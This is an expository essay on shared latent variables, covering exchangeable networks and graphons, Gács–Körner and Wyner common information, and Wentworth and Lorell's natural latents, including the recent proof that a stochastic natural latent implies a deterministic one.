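A network, or graph, consists of nodes and of links between some pairs of them, such as people and their friendships. A random network is exchangeable if renaming the nodes changes none of the probabilities. The probabilist David Aldous and the logician Douglas Hoover found the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for such networks. By the Aldous–Hoover theorem, the following procedure can produce any infinite exchangeable network:

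1. Choose a function W(x, y), with values between 0 and 1 and with W(x, y) = W(y, x). The choice may be random, like the choice of a coin's bias.
2. Give each node i a hidden label Uᵢ, drawn uniformly and independently from the numbers between 0 and 1.
3. Link each pair of nodes i and j with probability W(Uᵢ, Uⱼ), independently of the other pairs.

Mathematicians call W a graphon. Diaconis and Janson give the example of a network of boys and girls, in which the probability of a link depends only on the sexes of the two children. The square of possible pairs (x, y) then divides into four blocks, with W constant on each. From here on, W is fixed for each agent, so the labels are the only latents.

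We can also give each coin flip a hidden uniform label and have the flip land heads if its label is below the bias. Each label affects only one flip, so we can forget the labels and keep just the probability of heads. But a node's label affects all of that node's links, so we cannot drop it in the same way.

Let Alice's graphon be W(x, y) = xy, so that a label measures how sociable a person is. Someone with label x is linked to a randomly chosen other person with probability x/2, the average of xy over y. In an infinite network, that person is therefore friends with a share x/2 of all people, and Alice can recover every label by doubling this share. Her labels are determined latents. In a finite network, they are nearly determined. With a thousand other people, the typical error for someone with label 0.5 is about 0.03.

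Bob uses W(2x mod 1, 2y mod 1), where "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 1.4 and then 0.4. If x is uniform, so is 2x mod 1. Bob's link probabilities therefore have the same distribution as Alice's, and so do the networks the two models generate. Doubling a number and dropping the whole-number part removes its first binary digit after the point, so each of Bob's labels starts with an extra bit that affects no link.

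If Bob labels a node x, Alice labels it 2x mod 1 in every coupling over the network. Her label does not determine his, which contains an extra bit, and even someone who saw the whole infinite network would give that bit equal chances of being 0 and 1. If two agents both used Bob's graphon, their extra bits for a node could always agree, never agree, or be independent, and the network's links would not show which.

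### When two graphons give the same network

Relabelling is the only way in which different graphons can give the same network. To state this exactly, call a map from the interval [0, 1] to itself measure-preserving if it turns a uniform random number into another uniform random number, as doubling mod 1 does. Two graphons W and W′ give networks with the same distribution exactly when there are measure-preserving maps φ and φ′ such that

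W(φ(x), φ(y)) = W′(φ′(x), φ′(y))

for almost all x and y. Hoover first obtained a criterion of this kind using model theory, a branch of logic, and Olav Kallenberg later found a probabilistic proof. Graph theorists reached the same result from another direction, by studying the limits of growing sequences of finite graphs, and Diaconis and Janson showed how the two lines of work fit together.

The theorem needs two maps because a single map from one agent's labels to the other's may not exist. Borgs, Chayes and Lovász (2008), in *Moments of Two-Variable Functions and the Uniqueness of Graph Limits*, compare a graphon built by doubling with one built by tripling. Suppose Alice now uses W(2x mod 1, 2y mod 1) and Bob uses W(3x mod 1, 3y mod 1), with W(x, y) = xy as before. Alice's label contains a two-way choice that doesn't affect the links, and Bob's contains a three-way choice that doesn't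 either. Neither label can be a function of the other, because a fair three-way choice cannot determine a fair two-way one, or vice versa. But we can draw a uniform number z for each node and let Alice's label be 3z mod 1 and Bob's be 2z mod 1. Both models then link two nodes z and z′ with probability (6z mod 1)(6z′ mod 1).

Borgs and colleagues also state the general theorem in terms of a coupling. Two graphons W and W′ give the same network exactly when there is a joint distribution for pairs of labels (x, x′), with each label uniform on its own, such that two independent pairs (x, x′) and (y, y′) satisfy W(x, y) = W′(x′, y′) with probability one. If we draw such a pair independently for each node and link nodes with the probability on which the two models agree, we get one network that fits both. So the coupling of the label spaces yields a coupling over the observables, of the kind Alice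 and Bob needed for their coin.

Removing the parts of the labels that don't affect link probabilities brings the two agents' labels much closer to matching. Borgs and colleagues call two label values twins if they have the same link probabilities with almost all other labels. In Bob's original doubled graphon, for example, 0.2 and 0.7 are twins, since both become 0.4. If neither agent's graphon has twins, apart from a negligible set of labels, and the label spaces meet a mild technical condition, an invertible map takes one agent's label space to the other's. For example, Alice's xy and the reversed graphon (1 − x)(1 − y) are related by the map from x to 1 − x. One agent's label then measures sociability and the other's measures reserve, and each is a function of the other.

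But an invertible map between the label spaces does not always fix how the labels of particular nodes are related. Suppose people fall into two equally large groups, with a link probability of 3/4 within a group and 1/4 between groups. Alice and Bob both use this model and call the groups "red" and "blue". The network determines who belongs with whom, because two members of the same group share 5/16 of all people as friends, compared with 3/16 for members of different groups. It does not determine which group is red, since swapping the colours changes no link probability. The colours are therefore undetermined latents, although only one bit is undetermined for the whole network, because Alice's and Bob's colours either agree for everyone or differ for everyone. They could fix this bit by agreeing to call node 1's group red, which would make the colours determined latents.

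The convention of sorting nodes by their share of neighbours works for Alice's graphon xy, but Orbanz and Roy explain why it does not work in general. In the two-group network, everyone has links to half of all people, so the sorting does not separate anyone. The share also cannot distinguish the two-group network from one that links every pair with probability 1/2.

### What survives a change of labels

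The two-group network does have more triangles. Three random people are all friends with one another with probability 9/64, compared with 8/64 if every link has probability 1/2. Triangles are one example of a subgraph frequency, the probability that randomly chosen nodes have a given pattern of links. For a pattern F, it is the integral

t(F, W) = ∫ ∏ W(xᵢ, xⱼ) dx₁ … dxₖ

where the product runs over the links in F and k is its number of nodes. For Alice's xy, the frequency of triangles is 1/27, and it is also 1/27 for the graphons built by doubling and tripling. Borgs and colleagues proved that the full list of subgraph frequencies determines a graphon up to relabelling. The frequencies play the part that the averages of B, B², B³ and so on play for a coin. Orbanz and Roy conclude that W is not identifiable as a function, but that it becomes identifiable if we count all graphons with the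 same subgraph frequencies as one.

These frequencies describe the network as a whole, but a node's limiting share of neighbours is also the same in every model of the network, since anyone can read it off from the links. The probability W(Uᵢ, Uⱼ) of a link between nodes i and j is the same in every model too. Anyone can recover it from an infinite network by collecting the nodes that have nearly the same overlap of neighbours with all other nodes as i does, doing the same for j, and measuring the share of possible links between the two collections that exist. The link probability is therefore a determined latent, and Alice and Bob must agree on it for every pair, even when neither can translate the other's labels.

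All this depends on each node having a great many links. In an infinite exchangeable network, the expected number of links per node is either zero or infinite. Orbanz and Roy note that real networks are different, since the average user of a social network with billions of users does not have billions of friends. If people have a few hundred friends each no matter how large the network grows, everyone's limiting share of neighbours is zero, and Alice can no longer recover her labels by doubling it.

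## The information shared by two noisy copies of a bit

Unlimited observations were enough to determine the bias of a coin and the sociability of a person. A single pair of observations determines much less, and information theorists have worked out how much information two such variables share.

Two fair bits, X1 and X2, differ with probability 0.1, as the readings of two unreliable sensors attached to one switch might. The pairs 00 and 11 each have probability 0.45, and 01 and 10 each have probability 0.05. The most familiar measure of the information they share is the mutual information, I(X1; X2) = H(X1) − H(X1 | X2), the number of bits by which learning X2 reduces the uncertainty about X1. X1 has an entropy of 1 bit, and 0.469 bits remain once X2 is known, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits.

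Mutual information measures how much information the two bits share, but it does not specify a variable that contains that information. Alice and Bob can only compare latents, so they need such a variable. The two standard candidates are very different.

### The largest variable that each part determines

In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner proposed taking the highest-entropy variable that an observer can compute from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. This variable, the common part, is the largest redundant latent, and its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of two camera systems that watch the same road intersection but use different labels. One system calls an object a "car" where the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs. The finest description that both systems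 can work out from their own labels is whether the object is a light vehicle, a heavy vehicle or a person.

*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) explains a simple way to find the common part. The method uses a graph with a dot for every value of X1 and every value of X2, and a line between two dots if their values can occur together. The common part is the connected piece of the graph that contains the observed values. A variable that can be computed from either side alone must be constant on each piece, so every redundant latent is a function of the common part. The common part is therefore unique up to relabelling. The observations also determine it, so Alice and Bob have the same one in every coupling.

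All four pairs of values are possible for the two noisy bits, as they are for the two coin flips, so the common part is constant and the Gács–Körner quantity is 0 bits.

Gács and Körner considered two people in separate rooms who see long runs of X1 and X2 from the same draws. Without communicating, each computes a string, and the two strings must match with a probability that approaches 1 as the runs get longer. The most information per draw that such strings can contain is the entropy of the common part, so pooling many draws and tolerating rare errors does not raise this limit. With the noisy bits, the two people cannot reliably agree on a single fair bit. The highest correlation between any function of one person's data and any function of the other's is 0.8, and it does not rise when they pool draws. They can therefore agree on a fair bit at most (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% of the time, which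 they achieve by each reporting the first bit they saw.

### The mediator that carries the least information

*The common information of two dependent random variables* (Wyner, 1975) instead defines common information as the smallest value of I(X1, X2; W), the information that W carries about the pair, among all mediators W.

X1 is a mediator, and it carries 1 bit about the pair. To find a better one, let W be a fair bit, and let X1 and X2 be copies of it that are flipped independently with probabilities a and b. X1 and X2 differ when exactly one of the copies is flipped, and this has probability 0.1 whenever

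(1 − 2a)(1 − 2b) = 0.8

Setting a = 0 makes W equal to X1, setting b = 0 makes it equal to X2, and a continuous range of mediators lies in between. Wyner showed that the symmetric choice, a = b = (1 − √0.8)/2 ≈ 0.053, gives the mediator that carries the least information about the pair. The pair has an entropy of 1.469 bits, and each bit has an entropy of 0.298 bits given W, so W carries 1.469 − 2 · 0.298 = 0.873 bits about the pair.

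The coin from the start of the report is another example. Its two flips differ with probability 3/8, for which the same formula gives a = 1/4. Each flip followed Alice's lean with probability 3/4, so her lean was a latent that achieves Wyner's minimum. It carries 0.33 bits about the flips.

Wyner's quantity is also the amount of randomness two machines must share to produce X1 and X2 with the right joint statistics when they cannot communicate. Each machine has its own source of randomness, and both receive one shared random string. For long sequences, the string must contain about 0.873 bits per pair.

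The two quantities are easier to compare in a second task, which Wyner studied with Robert Gray. A sender who sees both bits broadcasts one message to two receivers and sends each of them a private message. One receiver has to recover X1 and the other X2. Over many draws, the three messages must total at least 1.469 bits per pair. Wyner's quantity is the length of the shortest broadcast that keeps the total at this minimum. Here the broadcast is 0.873 bits and each private message is 0.298 bits. Each receiver then gets 1.171 bits to recover a single bit, so it receives some information it doesn't need. If no receiver may be sent more than the entropy of its own variable, the length of the longest possible broadcast is the Gács–Körner quantity, which is 0 bits here.

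Ahlswede and Körner (2006), in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a manuscript from 1974, objected to calling Wyner's quantity common information because it can exceed the mutual information. They thought it meaningless to ask which notion is right, since the answer depends on how the senders and receivers are connected. That seems right, and we need both quantities to compare latents, because one measures what an observer can learn from either part alone and the other measures what it takes to explain the dependence between the parts.

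### Two agents with the same model

Wyner's W is not a function of the two bits. Bayes' rule gives

| X1, X2 | Probability | Chance that W is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.45 | 0.997 |
| 1, 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.003 |

Seeing both bits still leaves an average of 0.127 bits of uncertainty about W, so Alice has to extend the space of four pairs, as she did for the lean.

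Now let Bob extend the space in the same way, with his own W and exactly the same probabilities. When X1 and X2 match, both agents' latents almost certainly have the matching value. Each is an exception 0.3% of the time, and the exceptions may coincide or not, so the two latents agree with a probability between 0.994 and 1. When X1 and X2 differ, each W is an even choice, and the probability that they agree can be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest overall probability of agreement is

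0.9 · 0.9938 + 0.1 · 0 ≈ 0.894

and the highest is 1. Under the conditionally independent coupling, it is 0.9 · 0.9938 + 0.1 · 0.5 ≈ 0.944.

Alice and Bob both predict the two bits perfectly, but, as with the lean, their observations cannot show whether they mean the same thing by W. Observing more pairs would not narrow the range, because each pair comes with a new W.

The agents might try to avoid the problem by accepting only mediators that are functions of the pair, a restriction that Karakasis and Saad also consider. For the noisy bits, the mediators of this kind that carry the least information are X1 and X2 themselves, at 1 bit each. If Alice picks X1 and Bob picks X2, the observables fix the relation between their latents, but the latents agree only 90% of the time. This is worse than the 94.4% they would get from two copies of Wyner's W under conditional independence.

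### More than one best mediator

Choosing the mediator with the least information doesn't always single out one latent. Suppose X1 is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and X2 is either the same number or the next one (with 0 after 2), each with probability 1/2. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) proves a result that covers this case. The possible pairs can be arranged in a table with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. If the possible pairs are all equally likely, every row contains the same number of them, and no rectangle made up entirely of possible pairs contains more of them than a single row does, then no mediator carries less information than X1.

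Here each row has two possible pairs and no rectangle of possible pairs has more, so X1 achieves Wyner's minimum, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The same is true of the columns, so X2 achieves it too. If Alice uses X1 and Bob uses X2, both latents are best mediators and both are determined by the pair, but someone who knows Bob's still needs a full bit to specify Alice's. A latent consisting of a private coin toss and whichever of X1 or X2 the toss selects also carries 1.585 bits about the pair. Both determined and undetermined latents can therefore achieve the minimum.

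Bruno and Vaccaro's main result is that computing Wyner's quantity is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it for every table unless P = NP. Approximating it very closely is also NP-hard. Two agents with limited computing power who search for the simplest mediator could therefore stop at different ones, even where the simplest is unique.

If a third observable X3 is another noisy copy of W, a theorem of Joseph Kruskal that Karakasis and Saad describe implies that only one model with a two-valued mediator fits the three bits, up to relabelling. This removes the continuous range of choices for a and b. But as with three mental tests, the model's parameters still do not determine the value of W on a particular draw.

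### When the three quantities coincide

The Gács–Körner quantity is at most the mutual information, which is at most Wyner's quantity. All three are equal exactly when the common part is also a mediator, and therefore a natural latent.

One half of the proof takes a line. Let V be the common part. Since V is a function of X1 and also of X2,

I(X1; X2) = H(V) + I(X1; X2 | V)

The last term is the information the two parts still share once V is known. The Gács–Körner quantity equals the mutual information exactly when this term is zero, that is, when V is a mediator.

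For the other half, suppose that a mediator W carries only I(X1; X2) bits about the pair. Any mediator must carry at least that much about X1 alone and about X2 alone. So once we know X1, learning X2 gives no more information about W, and the same holds with the two exchanged. The probabilities for W are therefore the same along every connection in the drawing of possible pairs, so they depend only on V. W then carries at most H(V) bits about the pair, and all three quantities must be equal. Ahlswede and Körner found it somewhat surprising that equality on one side forces equality on the other.

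In a simple case, A, B and C are independent fair bits, with X1 = (A, B) and X2 = (A, C). The common part is A, and all three measures equal 1 bit. In general, the condition requires each observable to consist of V and a private remainder, with the two remainders independent given V. If X1 is instead the product A · B and X2 is A · C, the observables are still independent given A, but A cannot always be recovered from either one. All four pairs of values are possible, so the Gács–Körner quantity is 0.

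This condition is rare because the common part can vary only if certain pairs of values are impossible. Unless they are perfectly correlated, two test scores with a joint normal distribution have no such pairs, so their Gács–Körner quantity is 0. Even slight noise can also remove the common part. *An information theoretic necessary condition for perfect reconstruction* (2023) considers a variable with N equally likely values and a copy that moves to the next value with probability ε. The common part has log₂ N bits at ε = 0 (about 20 bits for a million values) but 0 bits for any ε strictly between 0 and 1.

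Noisy bits show how differently the other measures behave:

| Chance that the bits differ | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner | Lowest agreement between Alice's W and Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 | 0.894 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.332 | 0.5 |

An error rate of one in a thousand eliminates the common part but has almost no effect on whether Alice and Bob can understand each other. A Gács–Körner quantity of zero therefore means only that they share no exactly redundant latent, and they may still have latents that nearly match.

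### Allowing for small errors

Several approximate versions are meant to repair this. Karakasis and Saad describe one that allows any function of X1 that X2 determines to within δ bits. For the noisy bits, the only non-constant function of X1 is X1 itself, up to relabelling, and X2 leaves 0.469 bits of it unknown. The approximate quantity is therefore 0 if δ is below 0.469 and 1 bit otherwise. The jump remains, but it now depends on a tolerance that Alice and Bob have to choose.

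Another version, designed for training neural networks, allows W to be random but requires values of X1 and X2 that can occur together to give the same probabilities for W. If the variables are discrete, those probabilities must again be constant on each connected piece of the drawing, so W can carry no more information about X1 than the common part does. Any practical gain must come from enforcing the requirement loosely, as the training method does by penalizing differences between the two sets of probabilities.

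A third version connects the two original quantities. Yu and Tan describe a curve that gives the information a latent needs to reduce the remaining correlation between X1 and X2 to β. Correlation again means the highest correlation that any functions of the two can reach. At β = 0 the curve gives Wyner's quantity, and as β approaches 1 it becomes the Gács–Körner quantity. For the noisy bits, the curve starts at 0.873 bits and reaches 0 at β = 0.8, because their correlation is only 0.8 to begin with.

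*Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (2026) extends both measures to receivers that need only approximate copies of their data. The measures still differ unless the broadcast message can hold all the information that the approximate copies share.

*Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that both exact measures stay the same if we replace each observable with a summary that keeps everything relevant to the other. For example, if Alice's sensor also records the room temperature, and this has no bearing on Bob's reading, neither measure changes. Given the relevant summaries, Wyner's best latent does not depend on the temperature either. Irrelevant detail in the observables therefore cannot make the two agents' latents differ, although removing it does not make an undetermined W determined.

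## Natural latents: when one agent's concept is a function of another's

The common part of two noisy observables is usually empty, and their best mediator is usually undetermined. A natural latent is both redundant and a mediator, and where one exists, it avoids both problems. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is also the only kind of mediator that Alice can be sure of translating into Bob's terms when she doesn't know which mediator he uses.

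In their setting, Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of X and on its division into X1 and X2, and each uses some mediator between the two parts as a latent. They may have learned from different data and may disagree about other parts of the world, as a reply to a reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out. The theorem is:

*Alice's latent is a function of every mediator that Bob could use exactly when her latent is natural.*

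Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any one chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. If Bob uses some other variable to explain why distant chunks are related, the temperature must be approximately a function of that variable.

### The proof in both directions

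One direction has a short proof. X1 is a mediator, so Bob could use it as his latent, and Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so Alice's latent must be a function of X2 as well. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and it is a mediator by assumption.

The theorem covers every mediator, so Bob can use raw data as a "concept", though this may seem like cheating. Wentworth and Lorell say their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints". If we had a reason to limit Bob to simpler latents, the guarantee might hold for more of Alice's latents.

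For the other direction, let Λ be Bob's latent and Λ′ be Alice's. We need the inequality

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2)

To derive it, split the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that X1 removes and the part that it leaves:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1)

The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X1), because extra knowledge never increases average uncertainty. As for the other term, Λ′ cannot give more information about X1 than Λ′ and X2 give together, so

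I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X1 | Λ, X2)

The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X2), since X1 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than remains once X2 is known. Adding the pieces gives the inequality. If Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant, all three terms on the right are zero, so her latent is a function of his.

This half of the proof doesn't require Alice's latent to be a mediator, so it also applies to a constant, which is redundant and trivially a function of anything Bob uses. Mediation makes her latent worth translating because it guarantees, in turn, that every redundant latent of Bob's is a function of hers. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two match.

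*Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates this with an example in which Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models them with a large neural network. If a researcher finds activations (internal values of the network) that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, possibly along with much else. If the researcher finds activations that can be estimated from either hundred alone, the bias must approximately determine them, but they may encode only part of it, such as how often the die lands on 1 or 2. Activations with both properties carry approximately the same information as the bias.

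Being a function of Bob's latent is a fairly weak relation. If Bob stores the first hundred rolls, Alice's bias is approximately a function of what he stores, but most people would not say he has the concept of a bias. The theorem also does not help find the function. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents use words for natural latents, but acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

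### How good the approximation is

Exact natural latents require an exact common part. Slight noise can remove that part, so the inequality matters most when its right-hand side is small but not zero. Suppose the coin with a uniformly distributed bias is flipped in two batches of a thousand, and Alice's latent is the median of the first batch while Bob's is the bias. The only nonzero term on the right-hand side is then the uncertainty about the median that remains given the second batch, which is 0.058 bits.

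Wentworth and Lorell's theorem counts the larger redundancy error twice, which bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias at about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two errors separately, as the inequality above does, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, which they leave as an exercise. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) cautions that a low conditional entropy may not make one variable "approximately a function" of another in every other sense. It does guarantee that the best guess of the first variable from the second is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. At 0.058 bits, the best guess of the median from the bias is wrong less than 3% of the time. For large variables, a low error rate doesn't guarantee a low conditional entropy. If a guess at a million-bit string is right 99.9% of the time but gives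 no information about the string otherwise, the conditional entropy can still be around a thousand bits.

### Whose joint distribution?

The inequality contains both latents, so it assumes they have a joint distribution. In a forum discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work, a reader asked whether the theory assumes that an agent's latent shares a probability space with all other possible latents. Wentworth replied that P(X) and the two conditional distributions do not define the joint distribution, and that it was unclear what that distribution would mean or whose it would be.

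He tentatively answered that one agent might be trying to reason about the other's latent along with its own. That agent can resample one of the latents, drawing it afresh from its distribution given X, which gives the conditionally independent coupling. Wentworth called the construction "a bit fishy conceptually" and was not convinced it was the best way to handle the problem.

He was right to be uneasy about resampling as a general method, because two agents who posit a lean for the same coin may mean the same lean, and resampling would make their leans disagree 30% of the time. But the theorem about natural latents does not depend on this choice. Its inequality follows from entropy rules that hold in any joint distribution. On the right-hand side, I(X1; X2 | Λ) depends only on Bob's model, and the two redundancy terms depend only on Alice's. Every coupling over the observables agrees with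 both models, so the same bound holds in all of them.

The left-hand side can still vary. Suppose Alice and Bob each use a copy of Wyner's best mediator W for the two noisy bits that differ 10% of the time. The bound is 0 + 0.298 + 0.298 ≈ 0.60 bits, while the uncertainty about Alice's W given Bob's is 0 if the two always agree, 0.31 bits under the conditionally independent coupling, and 0.49 bits if they agree as rarely as the models permit. With an exactly natural latent, the left-hand side cannot vary, because the observed variables determine a redundant latent and so allow only one coupling with any other latent.

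### The stochastic definition

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work on natural latents used a weaker redundancy condition. It required only that Alice's latent Λ′ be independent of each part given the other, so that I(Λ′; X1 | X2) and I(Λ′; X2 | X1) are both zero. Λ′ did not have to be a function of either part. A mediator that meets this weaker condition is a *stochastic* natural latent, and one that satisfies the stricter definition is a *deterministic* natural latent.

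Suppose X1 and X2 both equal a fair bit B, and Alice's latent is the pair (B, N), where N is a private coin toss. Given either copy of B, the other copy provides no further information about the pair, so (B, N) is a stochastic natural latent. Bob can use (B, M), where M is his own coin toss. Both latents satisfy every condition, but the agents share only B. The observables do not determine how N relates to M.

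The weaker definition can describe concepts that the stricter one excludes. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, and vice versa. The temperature is then approximately a stochastic natural latent, even though you still don't know its exact value. The corresponding deterministic latent is roughly whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs.

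The guarantee for stochastic latents is also weaker. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* states that Alice's latent can be computed from Bob's plus some noise that is independent of everything else, including X. Unlike the deterministic guarantee, this one depends on the coupling. Let X1 be a pair of independent fair bits (B, C) and let X2 be B, with (B, N) and (B, M) as the two latents again. Under the conditionally independent coupling, N is independent of X and M, so the guarantee holds. But the models also permit a coupling in which N is 1 exactly when M and C differ. N and M are each still independent of X, as the models require, but together they determine C. Alice's latent then adds information about X to what Bob's provides, so it can't be computed from Bob's plus independent noise.

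So Wentworth's fishy step was necessary in the stochastic theory but not in the deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell later described their stochastic paper as "mediocre", with an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in it. They had known that deterministic latents gave a cleaner theory, but worried that the stricter conditions would make the results less general.

### Does a stochastic natural latent imply a deterministic one?

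That worry would disappear if the existence of a stochastic natural latent always implied the existence of a deterministic one. In the exact case it does, for the same reason that the three measures of shared information coincided. As *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) also notes, an exact stochastic natural latent reveals nothing about X beyond the common part, so the common part is the deterministic natural latent. In the example with the private tosses, this latent is B.

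The approximate case turned out to be much harder. In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a prize for a proof, and that August Wentworth and Lorell thought they had one. Their argument relied on a claim in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) about latents that nearly satisfy both stochastic redundancy conditions. Replacing such a latent with a fresh sample from its distribution given X2 alone produces a new latent that is independent of X1 given X2 by construction. The post claimed that the new latent's error on the other condition was at most 9 times the original errors.

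Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen tried to improve the factor of 9, but after about 20 hours with the proof they found a fatal flaw in it (*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, 2026). The proof shrank all the errors by replacing the latent with a blank most of the time, then treated the tiny errors as squared distances in ordinary geometry. This approximation works if the ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give each outcome is close to 1. Shrinking probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.0002 and 0.0001 makes their difference tiny but leaves their ratio at 2.

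Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own computer searches but had attributed them to numerical error. They soon confirmed the problem and found that they could make the error grow by as large a factor as they liked, so no constant could replace the 9. They were then more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk" of their theory. Lorell later proved that resampling does approximately preserve the conditions if errors are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but this did not settle the original conjecture.

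The argument that working only with deterministic latents sacrifices no generality failed. This does not affect the paper's theorem about translation, which does not use resampling.

The conjecture looked more likely to be correct than its proof. Harwood observes in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two simple deterministic latents are always available. A copy of X1 is an exact mediator whose only error is a redundancy error of H(X1 | X2), so it works well when the parts are strongly correlated. A constant is exactly redundant and has a mediation error of I(X1; X2), so it works well when the parts are almost independent. In the main family of distributions that Gillen tested numerically, the best deterministic latent was one of these two, and its total error never seemed to exceed twice that of the best stochastic latent.

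We can check this on the two noisy bits. Wyner's W has no mediation error, and its two stochastic redundancy errors are 0.171 bits each, for a total of 0.342 bits. The best deterministic latent is a copy of one of the bits, and its total error is 0.469 bits, 1.37 times that of W.

In August 2026, Lorell announced a proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. He had produced it with the help of AI models, and the proof checker Lean had verified it. It shows that for any two finite observables, there is a function of the data whose total error as a deterministic natural latent is at most 1771 times the total error of any stochastic one. Lorell did not write the argument out in prose, saying it was "not suitable for even impolite human company". A reader who had independently formalized the conjecture confirmed that the proof also covered their version. In the comments,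 others cut the factor to 698 and then to 96, showed that it must be at least 1.948, and proved versions for more than two observables.

The theorem adds the errors together, and a counterexample shows why this matters. One commenter had hoped for a version in which the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the stochastic one, and only its redundancy error grows. Another commenter's AI model, Claude Opus 5, found a counterexample using the noisy bits. Suppose that Alice's latent reveals X1 at random one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, slightly below a constant's 0.531, and its redundancy error is only 0.005 bits. A constant therefore has slightly too much mediation error, and every other function of the data has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times as large as Alice's. The counterexample is correct but fragile, because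 allowing another 0.005 bits of mediation error would make the constant acceptable.

Suppose Alice's stochastic latent has total error ε, and let Γ be the function of the data that the new theorem provides. Her latent is nearly a mediator and Γ is nearly redundant, so by the inequality, the uncertainty about Γ given her latent is at most ε + 96ε = 97ε. Bob's latent also nearly determines Γ if it is nearly a mediator. Both latents then contain approximately the same function of the data, whatever private noise the agents add and however that noise is coupled.

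With a constant of 96, though, the result is only useful for very small errors. A constant latent already has a total error of I(X1; X2), so Γ may be constant unless ε is less than about 1% of the mutual information. For the noisy bits, ε would have to be below about 0.0055 bits, which is far less than the error of Wyner's W. If the true constant is close to 2, as Lorell expects, the result will apply much more widely.

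### What Alice and Bob must still share

The theorem removes the need to choose a coupling, but Alice and Bob must still agree on how to divide the observables. Suppose a kitchen and a cellar are each hot or cold, independently and with equal probability, and each room has a mercury thermometer and a digital one. If we divide the four readings by type of thermometer, each part reveals both temperatures, so the natural latent is the pair of temperatures and contains 2 bits. If we divide them by room, the two parts are independent and the natural latent is a constant. If Alice divides by type and Bob by room, he can use a constant as his mediator, and her latent is not a function of it, even though they agree on the probability of every reading and both follow the rules for their own division.

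How the observables are divided also affects how good an approximate natural latent is. For the coin with a uniform bias, knowing a batch of a thousand flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of another batch, but knowing a single flip from that other batch leaves 0.81 bits. For this reason, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends grouping a long list of observables into two or three large chunks, since redundancy across two or three is enough to show that two latents match. This works well for rolls of a die, where any large chunk will do. The right chunks for a photograph or a conversation are less clear, and Wentworth and Lorell do not explain how agents would come to agree on them.

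Bob's latent must also be a mediator, or nearly one. If he divides the readings by type of thermometer but his latent is only the temperature of the kitchen, the two parts still share 1 bit given that latent. The inequality then allows 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's pair of temperatures, which equals the actual uncertainty. An agent with no interest in the cellar might well be satisfied with such a latent, so the guarantee does not cover agents who explain only the correlations they care about.

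Finally, the latents must concern the same draws of X. This is easy to satisfy for deterministic natural latents, because each is a rule for labelling data. Even if Alice and Bob have never observed the same gas, either of them can apply both rules to the next one and check whether the labels match. They could not compare private coin tosses this way, because the data don't determine how a coin lands.

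### Tiny mixtures

The agents must also agree on the distribution of X, and a small disagreement can make a very large difference. In the example from *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), someone sends a random million-bit string, X1, over a channel, and a million-bit string, X2, comes out. X2 is a copy of X1 if the channel works, and is random and independent of X1 if the channel is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 1/2⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

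For Alice, X1 is approximately a natural latent. It is an exact mediator, and the only uncertainty about it given X2 comes from the chance that the channel is broken, which contributes a million bits times 1/2⁵⁰, or about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is approximately a natural latent. It is exactly redundant, and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit. So both agents have natural latents with tiny errors, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

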